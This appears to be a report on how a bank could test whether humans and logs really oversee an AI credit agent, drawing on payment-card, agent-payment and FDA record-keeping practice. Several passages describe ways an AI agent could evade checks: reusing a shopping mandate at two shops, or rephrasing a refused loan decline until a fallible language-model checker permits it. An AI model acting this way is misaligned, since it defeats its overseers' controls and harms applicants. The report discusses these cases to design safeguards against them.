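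The study closest to the bank's situation is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. They asked 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job. Each participant saw 12 pairs and was paid according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task. For loans, performance meant how much the applicant had paid back. Some participants decided alone. Others got advice either from an AI that ignored gender and nationality or from one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

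Participants followed the second AI as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They also overrode the fair AI in ways that suited their own prejudices. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Choosing between pairs in a game is simpler than reviewing a loan file, but the participants were professionals with money at stake.

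*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. The bank can make checking easier by displaying the payslip next to the income figure that the agent took from it. Written explanations are less dependable. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that they can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone.

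Human review can also work well. In the trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists used an AI called AMIE and reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of its responses. The researchers found that the cardiologists usually identified such statements and that doctors and AI together made fewer errors overall. However, the cardiologists reported the false statements themselves, so the 6.5% excludes any they missed.

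### Whether the law should rely on human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that most people can't do what the policies expect of them. Green also thinks the policies cause harm, because a nominal human check makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person who signed off. He would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm before adopting it, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

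In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Johann Laux (2024) argues that institutions should expect overseers to lack competence or have bad incentives, and should limit the damage when they do. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* notes that oversight sometimes succeeds, as when child welfare experts in the UK corrected wrong algorithmic advice. It proposes that the law require oversight to be tested.

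These positions agree that nobody should assume oversight works. They differ more on what should happen if it fails a test. In Green's view, the organisation should not use the algorithm for that decision. A bank would be tempted to keep the agent and retrain its reviewers instead. The bank should therefore decide before testing what result would make it withdraw the agent from a type of case, because otherwise it can find a reason to accept almost any score.

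### Time per case

The 12 reviewers each work 21 eight-hour days a month, for a total of 2,016 hours. That allows about 24 minutes for each of the 5,000 cases, or about 18 minutes if meetings and breaks take two hours a day.

If the log shows a median of nine seconds, the faster half of the cases, 2,500 in all, took at most nine seconds each and at most 6.25 of the 2,016 hours together. There may be an innocent explanation. The timer might start only when the reviewer opens the final decision screen, after reading the documents elsewhere, or many cases might lack a signature and need only a glance. But if the reviewers opened no documents in those cases, the bank would have trouble claiming they had reviewed them.

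The auditor should look at the full range of review times for each reviewer and type of case, because an average can hide cases handled in batches. If a reviewer spends 48 minutes on one case and none on the next, the average is 24 minutes. A long review time doesn't prove attention either, since a file can stay open while the reviewer is at lunch.

### Why override rates prove little

The override rate is the share of cases in which reviewers change the agent's proposed decision. A rate near zero may mean that reviewers approve everything or that the agent is nearly always right. A high rate may mean that reviewers catch many errors or introduce their own.

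Suppose the agent is wrong in 200 of the 5,000 referred cases, and two teams each override the agent in 150 cases, so both have an override rate of 3%. If every override by one team corrects an error, 50 errors remain. If the other team picks cases at random, it will correct about six wrong decisions and reverse about 144 correct ones.

Human reviewers can make outcomes worse by overruling an algorithm. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on human oversight, describes research in which US judges often overruled an algorithm's recommendations in ways that harmed defendants. A later study he cites found that following the recommendations would have considerably reduced imprisonment without making the public less safe.

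Rates also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a study in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. A rate from the bank's first month with the agent would be weak evidence of the rate in the second year.

Successful appeals offer some evidence from outside the review team, but few people appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal, according to an internal document that ProPublica obtained. The bank would miss most errors if it counted only those that applicants appealed.

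### A blind second review

The bank can ask a second reviewer to decide a random sample of cases again, using the applicant's documents but without seeing the agent's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding that people rate such methods less favourably than easier ones, so the bank may prefer to use them only on a sample. A second review of 250 cases at 24 minutes each would take 100 hours, or 5% of the team's time.

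Raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose both reviewers decline 90% of cases. Even if they decided at random, they would both decline 81% and both approve 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 85%, they have done only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, makes this visible:

(0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

On this scale, 0 means no better than chance and 1 means full agreement. When reviewers disagree, a third person has to work out who was right, and in a borderline case both decisions may be reasonable. If all the reviewers misunderstand the lending policy in the same way, they will agree and still be wrong.

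### Planted errors

Airport security uses a more direct test, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. The bank can similarly send its reviewers invented applications in which the agent's proposal contains a known error, such as an income figure that does not match the payslip.

Suppose the bank plants 200 such cases and the reviewers catch 150, or 75%. The 95% confidence interval is approximately

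0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.75 ± 0.06

or 69% to 81%. If the agent made 100 real errors that were equally hard to spot, reviewers would miss between 19 and 31 of them. The true range is somewhat wider, because the same 12 people reviewed all the cases and some are better at it than others.

One month of results is too little to rank individual reviewers fairly. Each reviewer would see about 17 planted cases, and for someone who caught 13 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 53% to 90%.

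Planted cases can also help interpret the median review time of nine seconds. Suppose reviewers caught 56 of the 100 planted errors they reviewed in nine seconds or less, and 94 of the 100 they reviewed more slowly. The fast reviews would then be missing 44% of the errors, whatever the reason for their speed.

The bank needs correct proposals for comparison, because a reviewer who rejected every proposal would catch all 200 errors. If reviewers also overrode 40 of 200 proposals known to be correct, their false alarm rate would be 20%.

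Some errors, such as discrimination, may not be visible in any single file. To test for discrimination, the bank could plant pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's nationality and send them to different reviewers. If reviewers upheld the decline more often for one nationality, the bank would have evidence of bias.

An outside auditor should choose which errors to plant, since the bank might choose easy ones. Before the month begins, the auditor can give a witness a salted hash of the list of planted cases, so that neither the bank nor the auditor can later drop cases the reviewers missed. The loan system must stop planted cases from producing real loans or credit bureau requests, and the monthly count of decisions must exclude the planted cases.

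People also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Adding 200 errors to 5,000 cases may make reviewers more alert than usual, so the measured detection rate could be too high. Planting fewer errors over a longer period would reduce this effect.

### Gaming and staff surveillance

Reviewers adapt to whatever their managers measure. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors received monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases, although Cigna says the doctors had no incentive to refuse claims. If the bank set a minimum of ten minutes per case, reviewers could leave files open while doing something else. A target for overrides would encourage them to change borderline decisions at random. If they had to give reasons, they might copy sentences or ask a chatbot to write them. They might also warn one another about planted cases.

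Planted errors are harder to game than the other measures, because the easiest way to catch a well-hidden error is to read the file. They work best if the bank uses them to improve the review process. If reviewers could be fired for missing one error, they would have a strong reason to share what they know about the test with each other.

The bank could monitor reviewers in more detail by recording keystrokes, filming the screen or tracking their eyes, but these recordings are personal data, and the GDPR requires the bank to collect no more than it needs. In Germany, the works council would have to agree to such equipment. If the bank used AI to score its reviewers' performance, that system would itself be high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act.

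The bank usually needs to record only when each reviewer opened the case, opened each document and made a decision. It can report results for the whole team, look at individual records only when there is a specific concern, and delete those records on a fixed date. More monitoring could make the reviews worse if reviewers started clicking through every document just so the log would show they had opened it.

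### What no log can show

A reviewer can open every document, wait 24 minutes and write a sensible reason without paying attention to the case. Eye tracking would show where she looked but not what she understood. *Article 14 at runtime* gives three examples of oversight that exists but isn't effective: a log that nobody reads, a dashboard that shows only monthly averages, and a review queue that flags every event. Review by an attentive person with too many cases can be similarly ineffective.

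A log also can't show what the reviewer would have done if the facts had been different. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, one condition for meaningful human control is that the system's behaviour responds to the human's reasons. For the bank, this means a different payslip should have been able to change the decision. Planted cases test this for the team as a whole, but the record for application 21764 contains only the facts the reviewer saw and the decision she made.

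To check an individual case, the auditor can ask the reviewer to explain the decision with the file open, then compare her answer with the reasons in the record. But she may give a good explanation that she thought of only during the interview. The auditor should choose cases decided that day, because even a careful reviewer who handles 20 cases a day will have forgotten most of them three weeks later.

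## What card and bank payments teach about proof for each transaction

A disputed payment raises much the same problem as a reviewer's approval. The records show that somebody used a card or a phone, and the bank has to establish who did and what they agreed to. The payments industry relies partly on evidence from each payment, such as a code from the card's chip, and partly on periodic assessments of companies that handle card data.

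### The code from the card's chip

Chip cards follow a standard called EMV, after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. Based on the description by Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues in *Chip and PIN is Broken* (2010), a payment of €48.20 in a shop works roughly like this:

1. The terminal sends the card the amount, the currency, the type of transaction, a random number and its own report on the checks so far.
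2. The card adds a counter that goes up with every transaction. It then computes an authentication code, called a cryptogram, with a secret key that it shares with the bank that issued it.
3. The terminal forwards the cryptogram to the issuing bank, which recomputes it and also checks for a stolen card or insufficient funds.
4. The bank returns its decision with a code of its own, which the card verifies.
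5. The card produces a final code to confirm the payment. The terminal sends it to the bank and keeps a copy in case of a dispute.

In symbols, with K as the shared key and MAC as the function that computes the code:

cryptogram = MAC(K; amount, currency, type, random number, terminal's report, counter)

If someone changes €48.20 to €84.20 on the way to the bank, the bank's result will no longer match the card's cryptogram. The counter lets the bank recognise a reused cryptogram, but only if the bank checks the counter. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on card payments, notes that some issuers do not.

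The issuing bank shares the card's key, so it could have computed any cryptogram itself. A valid cryptogram therefore gives the bank good evidence that the card took part, but gives weaker evidence to a court that has reason to distrust the bank.

The terminal's report covers how the customer proved their identity. *The EMV Standard* (2020) lists the methods as a paper signature, a PIN, a check on the customer's own device, or a combination. Either the card or the issuing bank can check the PIN. The report mainly lists possible failures, such as too many wrong PINs. If nothing failed, it doesn't show which method succeeded.

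### A PIN check that the card never made

Murdoch and colleagues at the University of Cambridge showed that a terminal could record a PIN as verified when the card had not verified it. They entered a wrong PIN at a working shop terminal, the bank approved the payment, and the receipt read "Verified by PIN". They report doing this with cards from every major UK bank.

The system did not reliably link the record of the PIN check to the check itself. Murdoch and colleagues blame the design, which mistakenly treated the terminal's report as a list of possible failures rather than an account of what had happened. A report that listed no failures could therefore be taken to mean that the check had succeeded.

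The invented bank could make the same mistake with its credit agent. Suppose the enforcement point writes "no errors" whenever the affordability check reports none. A check that never starts also reports none, so the bank would sign a receipt for a check that didn't run. The check should therefore report success explicitly, and the loan system should treat a missing result as a refusal.

Some people in the industry responded to the finding by arguing that chip and PIN had still succeeded, because fraud with lost and stolen cards had fallen. Others thought criminals would find the method impractical, or that banks could detect it by comparing data they already received. Still others said customers would never have to pay, because the card's data would show that no PIN check had taken place.

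Murdoch and colleagues replied that the industry had produced no fix almost three months after they reported the problem. They had also helped customers in real disputes. In nearly all of these disputes, the banks were extremely reluctant to release the card's data and relied instead on summaries or the shop's printed receipt.

Responsibility was also unclear. When the researchers' critics blamed the issuing banks, those banks referred questions to the card schemes and trade associations. Ross Anderson, one of the researchers, complained in a post quoted in Schneier on Security's *Man-in-the-Middle Attack Against Chip and PIN* (2010) that none of the specifications listed the checks that issuers needed to make, so hundreds of issuers made their own mistakes.

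Criminals did use the method, despite the claim that they would not. Houda Ferradi and colleagues reported in 2015 that a gang had used about 40 altered cards for some 7,000 payments, worth just under €600,000. By then, the industry had added protections to cards and to the payment network. But *SoK* still attributes several flaws to optional settings and to issuer behaviour that the public specification doesn't cover. For the bank's receipts, somebody should be responsible for a written list of the checks that the loan system, the witness and the auditor must each make.

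### Tying an approval to an amount and a payee

EU law generally requires strong customer authentication for online payments. The customer has to provide two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and a physical trait (such as a fingerprint).

Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The customer's bank must show the customer the amount and the payee, and generate an authentication code specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. If a customer approves €250 to a garage, a criminal who intercepts the payment cannot use the code to send €2,500 to the garage or €250 to someone else.

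The same principle can tie a reviewer's approval to one exact loan instruction. But a customer can judge "€250 to the garage" at a glance, while a loan reviewer has to read several documents. The code is therefore better evidence of what the customer accepted than a similar code would be of a reviewer's judgement.

Some small or low-risk payments are exempt, so a missing code does not prove that the bank broke the rules. To justify the missing code, the bank needs a record of the exemption it used. A lender that sends only some applications to a person for review should likewise record the rule that exempted each application it didn't send.

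### The card industry's security standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to companies that store, process or transmit card data. The card schemes impose it through contracts with banks, which pass it on to merchants, rather than through law. Version 4.0.1 appeared in June 2024, and the last of its new requirements became mandatory on 31 March 2025.

The standard has a chapter on logs. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the intent of PCI DSS requirement 10?* (2014) explains that companies need an accurate, unaltered record of who did what, where, when and how. *Monitoring and Testing [Req 10-11]*, an unofficial summary, says the required fields include the time, the origin, success or failure, and the affected data or component. It also lists requirements to restrict access to logs, monitor them for unauthorised changes, and copy them promptly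 to a central server.

A company must also log every start, stop or pause of logging, according to WithPCI, an unofficial copy of the standard with commentary. It must keep logs for at least 12 months, twice the AI Act's minimum, with the latest three months immediately available, according to the same source.

WithPCI's *10.4.1 The following audit logs are reviewed at least once daily* covers all security events and the logs of critical systems. The bank could compare its loan decisions with the receipts daily too. If a fault began on 3 March, a daily comparison would reveal it after about 1,330 decisions, while a monthly one would let it continue for four weeks.

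PCI DSS also requires change-detection software, which must compare critical files with their earlier versions at least weekly and alert staff to unauthorised changes. A week would be too long for the bank's policy check, because an unapproved version could handle about 9,300 applications before anyone noticed. The software can compare a few small files every hour using very little computing power.

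The standard also covers failures of the controls themselves. WithPCI's *10.7.2 Failures of critical security control systems are detected, alerted, and addressed* applies to change detection, logging and log review, among other controls. The company must respond promptly to a failure, and a related requirement makes it document the cause and when the failure began and ended. The AI Act is less precise and does not expressly require a deployer to record when its logging was down.

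### What an assessor sees, and what happens afterwards

Large merchants and payment processors normally have a yearly assessment, often by a Qualified Security Assessor, a person the PCI Security Standards Council has approved. The assessor reads policies, inspects settings, interviews staff and tests samples of systems and records, then reports on each requirement. Smaller merchants can usually assess themselves with a questionnaire. In either case, the company chooses who does the work and pays for it.

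A sample of days can miss a short failure, just as a sample of loan decisions can miss a few lost receipts. If a control was down for five days in a year and the assessor examines records from 25 random days, there is about a 70% chance that none of them falls within the outage.

Verizon, whose consultants carry out these assessments, reported in its 2022 *Payment Security Report* that 43.4% of the organisations it assessed were fully compliant at an interim check between assessments in 2020, up from 27.9% in 2019. Those organisations do not represent the whole industry, one missed requirement was enough to lose full compliance, and the figures predate version 4.0.1. Still, they give little reason to assume that a company which passed in January was compliant in June.

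Several companies suffered breaches after passing security assessments. Heartland Payment Systems, a US card processor, passed an assessment in April 2008 and disclosed in January 2009 that intruders had stolen card data from its network. Target, a US retailer, was certified in September 2013, and intruders took about 40 million card numbers from its systems between late November and mid-December. Target's security software had raised alerts, but the company did not act on them in time, so the control ran but did not stop the theft.

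The industry replied that a certificate describes compliance at one point in time. After the Heartland breach, Visa's head of risk, Ellen Richey, said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant processors until it passed another assessment.

Richey's point is partly right, since a company can switch off a control the day after the assessor leaves. But it does little to show that compliance prevents breaches. If more than half of all companies miss at least one requirement at any given time, most breached companies will have missed one too, even if the standard has no effect. Investigators also search a breached company far more thoroughly than an assessor does a healthy one, so they are more likely to find a fault. A supervisor shouldn't accept a similar defence from the bank. If the bank presents a yearly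 certificate as evidence for March, it also needs records from March.

### Who pays when evidence is missing

Payment rules determine who bears a loss, which affects the records people keep. Merchants save delivery records and signed slips because they may need them to contest a chargeback, in which the card scheme reverses a payment after a complaint.

Chip cards changed who bore the loss from a disputed payment, which the industry calls a liability shift. In the UK, as Murdoch and colleagues describe it, the merchant paid if the payment was authorised by signature, and the customer paid if the records showed a PIN. The issuing bank kept most of the evidence and had less to lose from a fault in its own system, which Murdoch and colleagues call moral hazard.

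In one case, a customer's card was stolen on holiday and then used in a shop. His bank refused a refund because its records showed that a PIN had been used. He got the shop's receipts, which happened to include the terminal's report, and researchers found from them that the shop had accepted a signature. He then got his money back. In another case, in 2009, the bank and an official adjudicator both relied on the words "Verified by PIN" on a receipt.

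The evidence often no longer existed. Banks commonly kept transaction logs for only 120 days. In *Job v Halifax*, the bank destroyed its logs even though it knew the customer disputed the transactions. Murdoch and colleagues argue that banks should want to keep such data, because without it they cannot show the customer used the correct PIN. But banks have that incentive only if they lose disputes when they have no evidence.

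Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, if a customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated and accurately recorded the payment and that no technical fault affected it. A record that someone used the card or app does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment or was grossly negligent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day unless it suspects fraud by the customer.

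These rules do not fully cover a customer who approves a payment because a criminal has impersonated the bank. The authentication records are accurate, but the customer was deceived. A new Payment Services Regulation would require the bank to refund such payments in full if the customer promptly notifies the bank and reports the fraud to the police (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The bank would then have 15 business days to pay or give written reasons for refusing, and it could refuse only if it had objective grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. It would have to ask the customer what happened before concluding that they were grossly negligent, and it could not treat silence alone as proof.

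The new rules also make failed controls costly for banks. A bank must refund a transfer if it makes an error in checking whether the payee's name matches the account number. According to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, the regulation also links refunds to a failure to monitor transactions. Banks will therefore have a financial reason to keep proof that their monitoring ran on a disputed payment.

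The regulation is not yet law. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, as Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks*. A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December. Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force. If it enters into force in January 2027, they will apply from October 2028.

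The AI Act has no comparable rule for a declined loan, but the bank could adopt one. Whenever it couldn't produce a valid receipt for a decline, it would treat the application as unchecked and reconsider it at its own expense. Missing receipts would then cost the bank money even if no applicant complained.

### Signed mandates for purchases by AI agents

Most of this evidence assumes that the customer takes part in the payment. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, which is an industry body for authentication standards, calls for a shared way to prove what a user authorised an agent to do. One candidate is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed statements of permission, called mandates, as the proof.

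Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy running shoes for up to €120 while she is at work:

1. She approves the conditions on a screen that ordinary software controls, without a language model. This produces "open" mandates for the purchase and the payment, which name the agent's public key and should expire soon.
2. The agent finds shoes for €95, and the shop signs the exact terms of the sale.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates tied to a hash of those terms.
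4. The shop recomputes the hash and checks the terms against the customer's conditions. The company that supplies her payment details separately checks the payment mandate.
5. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts, including when they refuse.

If the customer is present, she approves the final terms herself. AP2 requires all validation to run in deterministic code, because it treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. UCP's *AP2 mandates* applies AP2 to a wider shopping standard and puts the shop's signature inside the statement that the customer's side signs. If either party later produces different terms, the signatures will not match.

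One safeguard still depends on the agent obeying it. AP2 forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one, so that it can't use one permission for several purchases. A dishonest agent could ignore this rule and approach two shops at once. Neither shop would see the other's sale, so the payment company or the card network would have to detect the second use. Wu and colleagues' single-use grants would address the same risk at the point where the action takes effect.

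PayPal, describing an earlier version of AP2, says that mandates give merchants "dispute-grade evidence". An investigator can check every signature and confirm that the receipts match the mandates. However, AP2's specification does not set rules for resolving disputes or for storing and retrieving the evidence. A valid mandate also proves less when the customer signed only conditions for the purchase. If she did not specify a shoe size and the agent buys the wrong one, all the signatures are still valid. The bank's manager faces the same problem after authorising an agent to decide loans up to €10,000, since the authorisation shows that the agent was entitled to decide but not that it decided well.

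### What transfers to AI oversight

When a customer pays by card, the issuing bank recomputes the cryptogram before it approves the payment, so it can block the payment if the code is wrong. A bank's loan system can likewise check a receipt before it makes a decline official. If an auditor first checks the receipts months later, they can only identify applicants the bank has already refused.

Three differences make AI oversight harder. The first is that it has no standard message format. Payment networks have common formats, so an issuing bank can process payments from terminals it has never seen. Draft receipt formats for AI agents differ even on whether to record the policy. A supervisor of 50 banks might therefore need many different programs to read their evidence, and each could contain mistakes.

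Payments also have a counterparty. The shop and the customer's bank each keep records of the same sale, and each may lose money if the other's record is wrong. When the agent declines a loan, the bank holds almost all the evidence, and the applicant has only a letter. The bank can partly make up for this with outside records, such as the credit bureau's invoice for every report the agent requested, but the bureau has no stake in whether the affordability check ran.

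Finally, people can dispute a payment quickly because they usually know whether they made it. A customer who sees €84.20 on her statement after spending €48.20 can complain that evening. But an applicant who is declined can't tell whether the check ran or whether a reviewer opened the file, and may never find out.

Disputes also give the payments industry a continuing measure of how well its controls work. Murdoch and colleagues cite industry figures in which losses on UK-issued cards rose from £563.1 million in 2004, while chip and PIN was being introduced, to £704.3 million in 2008. Losses from lost and stolen cards fell, so fraud probably moved to other kinds of payment. Nobody publishes a similar total for wrongly declined loans. The bank has to estimate it by re-deciding samples of cases and planting errors for its reviewers to find.

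## What medical devices and medicines teach about audit trails and validation

A patient can't tell whether a syringe is sterile, just as a declined applicant can't tell whether the affordability check ran. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore can't rely on complaints alone. It requires manufacturers to keep records of how they made and tested their products, and it sends inspectors to look for signs that the records are false.

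The Quality Management System Regulation covers medical devices, such as syringes and pacemakers, and the "current good manufacturing practice" (CGMP) rules cover medicines. Another federal regulation, 21 CFR Part 11, covers the electronic records that either set of rules requires.

### Audit trails and ALCOA

An audit trail shows who created, changed or deleted data, and when. eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, a section of 21 CFR Part 11, sets the main requirements for systems in which the people responsible for the records also control access. The computer must generate the trail and add the date and time. A change may not hide the earlier value. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record, and FDA must be able to copy it.

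An audit trail records legitimate changes as well as tampering. When a bank employee corrects an applicant's income, the trail should show the old and new figures, the employee's user account and the time of the change.

Part 11 leaves the manufacturer in charge of its own audit trail and doesn't require an outside witness. In 2003, FDA said it would not normally enforce Part 11's audit trail requirement while it re-examined the rule. Companies still had to meet the record-keeping duties in the underlying regulations.

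For medicines, FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains those duties using five principles known as ALCOA. The guidance isn't binding, but it cites binding rules for each principle. The bank could break all five:

| Principle | Failure at the bank |
|---|---|
| Attributable | Three reviewers share a login, so nobody knows which of them approved a case |
| Legible | The log contains reason code 17, but nobody kept the list of codes |
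| Contemporaneous | A reviewer writes the reasons for Monday's decisions on Friday |
| Original, or a true copy | The bank keeps a printout of a case and deletes the file with its history of changes |
| Accurate | The record gives an income of €2,400, but the payslip shows €3,400 |

FDA accepts shared accounts only for people who can view data but not change anything. It also recommends that system administrators be independent of the people responsible for the records. At the bank, the head of the review team should not be able to edit the team's log or turn off its audit trail.

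One of the recommendations comes from paper records. A quality department can issue numbered forms and account for every number afterwards, which reveals any missing form. The bank can likewise number each application when it arrives, before the agent sees it. If the agent drops application 20931, the record will show its number without a decision.

### A record for each device or batch

The device regulation, which took effect on 2 February 2026, mostly adopts ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management at device manufacturers. Under that standard, a "medical device file" contains the specifications and procedures for a product, and a separate record shows how the company made a particular device or batch. The older US rules called this separate record a device history record. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) explains that the agency dropped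 the name because the standard already requires most of the same contents.

The bank's lending policy corresponds to the device file, and its receipts to the batch records. Inspectors need both because they can't easily judge a batch record without the specification that applied at the time.

eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024) defines a batch as items of a single type, size or software version, among other characteristics, made under essentially the same conditions. The bank could similarly group decisions that share a model version, a policy version and the same settings. If it later found a fault in one combination, it could list every affected applicant instead of reopening the whole month.

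Batch records for medicines are more detailed. They list the materials and their weights, the test results, and the people who performed and supervised each significant step, according to MedDeviceGuide. They also show the actual yield against the theoretical one. If a plant weighs out enough ingredients for 100,000 tablets and counts 97,000, the record shows a shortfall of 3,000. The bank makes the same kind of check when it matches decisions with receipts.

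The plant's quality department must review the records before it releases the batch, and it must investigate any discrepancy.

Automated checks can help with such reviews, but they may check less than people assume. FDA reports that device manufacturers have had to recall products because automatic label readers missed errors. Many of these machines compare each label with a basic template and ignore details that differ between labels, such as the expiry date. FDA therefore requires a person to examine at least a representative sample of the labels a machine has checked. A program that checks whether every receipt has an income field could miss errors in the same way, because it would accept another applicant's income.

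Under the US rules, a missing record can have legal consequences even if the product is sound. A device counts as "adulterated" if its manufacturer breaks any applicable requirement of the regulation, and a similar rule applies to medicines. A sterile syringe can therefore be adulterated because of how the company made it. The AI Act doesn't treat loan decisions this way, so a loan refusal that wasn't logged still stands unless another law or the bank's own policy reverses it.

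### Repeating a test until it passes

Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of tablets, gets a failing result, and tests new samples until one passes. If it records only the last test, the record is accurate but gives a false picture of the batch. FDA calls this "testing into compliance" and prohibits it. Laboratories have disguised it by testing real samples during trial runs meant to check that an instrument works.

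A laboratory may disregard a failing result if an investigation finds a scientific reason, such as a faulty instrument. The laboratory still has to keep the original result and give it to the quality department with the investigation report.

The bank's agent could do something similar without anyone intending it. Suppose the agent is programmed to rephrase its request and try again whenever the check refuses a decline. If the check is a language model that wrongly permits 10% of improper declines, and its errors are independent, an improper decline has a 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, chance of being permitted at least once in five attempts. The final receipt would still be genuine, so the bank should also keep the receipts for refused attempts, and send a case to a person after a second refusal unless the facts have changed.

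### What inspectors compared in three cases

From 2014, FDA sent a growing number of warning letters about unreliable data. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) lists the conduct these letters describe. Companies disabled audit trails at the time of the inspection, discarded results and left failing results out of their reports. They also recorded activities that never took place, and people who had not done the review signed batch records.

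In 2005 FDA inspectors at Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, compared the original electronic test data with the laboratory's paper records and found that staff had replaced failing results with passing ones. The software had kept an audit trail, but the quality department had not reviewed it before releasing batches. The company recalled all its products and filed for bankruptcy that summer, and four former employees pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2007.

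In March 2013, inspectors at Wockhardt's plant in Waluj, India, found unofficial records torn in half in a waste area. The records covered about 75 batches of injectable medicines. According to FDA's warning letter, many of these batches had failed a visual inspection for defects, but the official records listed them as having passed. FDA blocked imports from the plant, and the MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator, recalled medicines made there as a precaution.

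Before an FDA inspection in January 2013, managers at a Fresenius Kabi Oncology plant in Kalyani, India, told staff to remove some records from the site and delete others from computers. The records would have shown that the plant was breaking manufacturing rules. The company pleaded guilty in 2021 and agreed to pay $50 million.

In the first two cases, inspectors found two conflicting accounts of the same test, and the official records alone would not have revealed either falsification. A tamper-evident log would not have solved the problem at Waluj, because staff could have entered the false results from the start. At the bank, the equivalent of the torn papers might be a spreadsheet where reviewers record their real opinions, or chat messages telling them to approve everything.

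The Able case also shows that an audit trail nobody reviews may help an investigator reconstruct the fraud later, but doesn't stop a bad batch from being released. FDA compares reviewing a trail to looking at crossed-out entries on paper. It says the people who review a record should also review the changes to it, and should do so before release where the rules require data review at that point.

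The bank can't have someone read the trail of all 41,200 applications, but software can select the unusual ones, such as those with a changed income, a repeated check, or a decision made under an administrator's account. If it selected 2% of applications, staff would have 824 to examine, which would take about 41 hours a month at three minutes each. Changes to settings and interruptions to the trail need a separate review because they may affect thousands of applications at once.

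### Visits and submitted files

FDA can also request records without visiting. *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), the manual for FDA's device inspectors, calls this a remote regulatory assessment and distinguishes it from an inspection, which generally requires officials to enter the site. A company must provide the requested records, and FDA may use them to prepare for a visit or in place of one. Inspectors can later collect the same documents again on site, which would let them compare the two copies.

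A company preparing a file has time to choose and tidy what it sends. An inspector who arrives without warning can open a computer nobody has prepared, look through the waste, and ask an employee to explain a test from that morning. The Kalyani plant used its advance notice to destroy evidence. In May 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced visits to foreign plants, which had often received weeks of notice.

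On such a visit, the bank's supervisor could ask for every decision from the previous hour, watch staff retrieve the receipts, and compare them with the loan system. It could also read the reviewers' instructions and messages. FDA treats even an email authorising the release of a batch of medicine as a record it may inspect. It also routinely asks for shipping records and other papers kept for different purposes, because these can help reconstruct what happened.

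Inspectors on a surprise visit see a few days of work at most and may not understand the software. A submitted log can cover every decision for a year, and a program can check all of it. The supervisor should therefore look for odd patterns in the log and make unannounced visits to test whether the log matches the work.

The new device regulation also lets inspectors read reports that the old rules protected, including internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) confirms that this includes records from before February 2026. Some companies had warned that such reports might become less complete or useful if inspectors could read them. FDA replied that manufacturers already show them to other regulators. That addresses the concern about extra work but not the one about candour. An auditor at the bank may hesitate to write "reviewers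 don't open the files" if the supervisor will read it. Penalising hidden problems more heavily than reported ones would reduce this risk.

### Validating what nobody can check afterwards

A sterility test uses up the device, so a manufacturer can test only a sample. FDA's standard sample for finished devices is 60 units. If all 60 pass, the true contamination rate could still be as high as 4.9%, at 95% confidence. The usual target for a sterilised device is no more than one contaminated unit in a million, and proving that by testing would use up about three million devices.

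In such cases, ISO 13485 requires validation, which means showing in advance that the process reliably gives the intended result. A manufacturer might put highly resistant microbes in the places hardest to sterilise, run the machine at the lowest permitted temperature for the shortest permitted time, and confirm that none survive. During production, the manufacturer records the temperature and time of every cycle. A cycle within the tested limits is good evidence that the batch is sterile.

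According to FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997), manufacturers generally validate a process before production and again when a change to it may affect the product. The guide also describes retrospective validation, which uses accumulated data about a product already on sale. A bank that has used its agent for a year might prefer this method, but the method would work badly if the log were missing the cases that went wrong.

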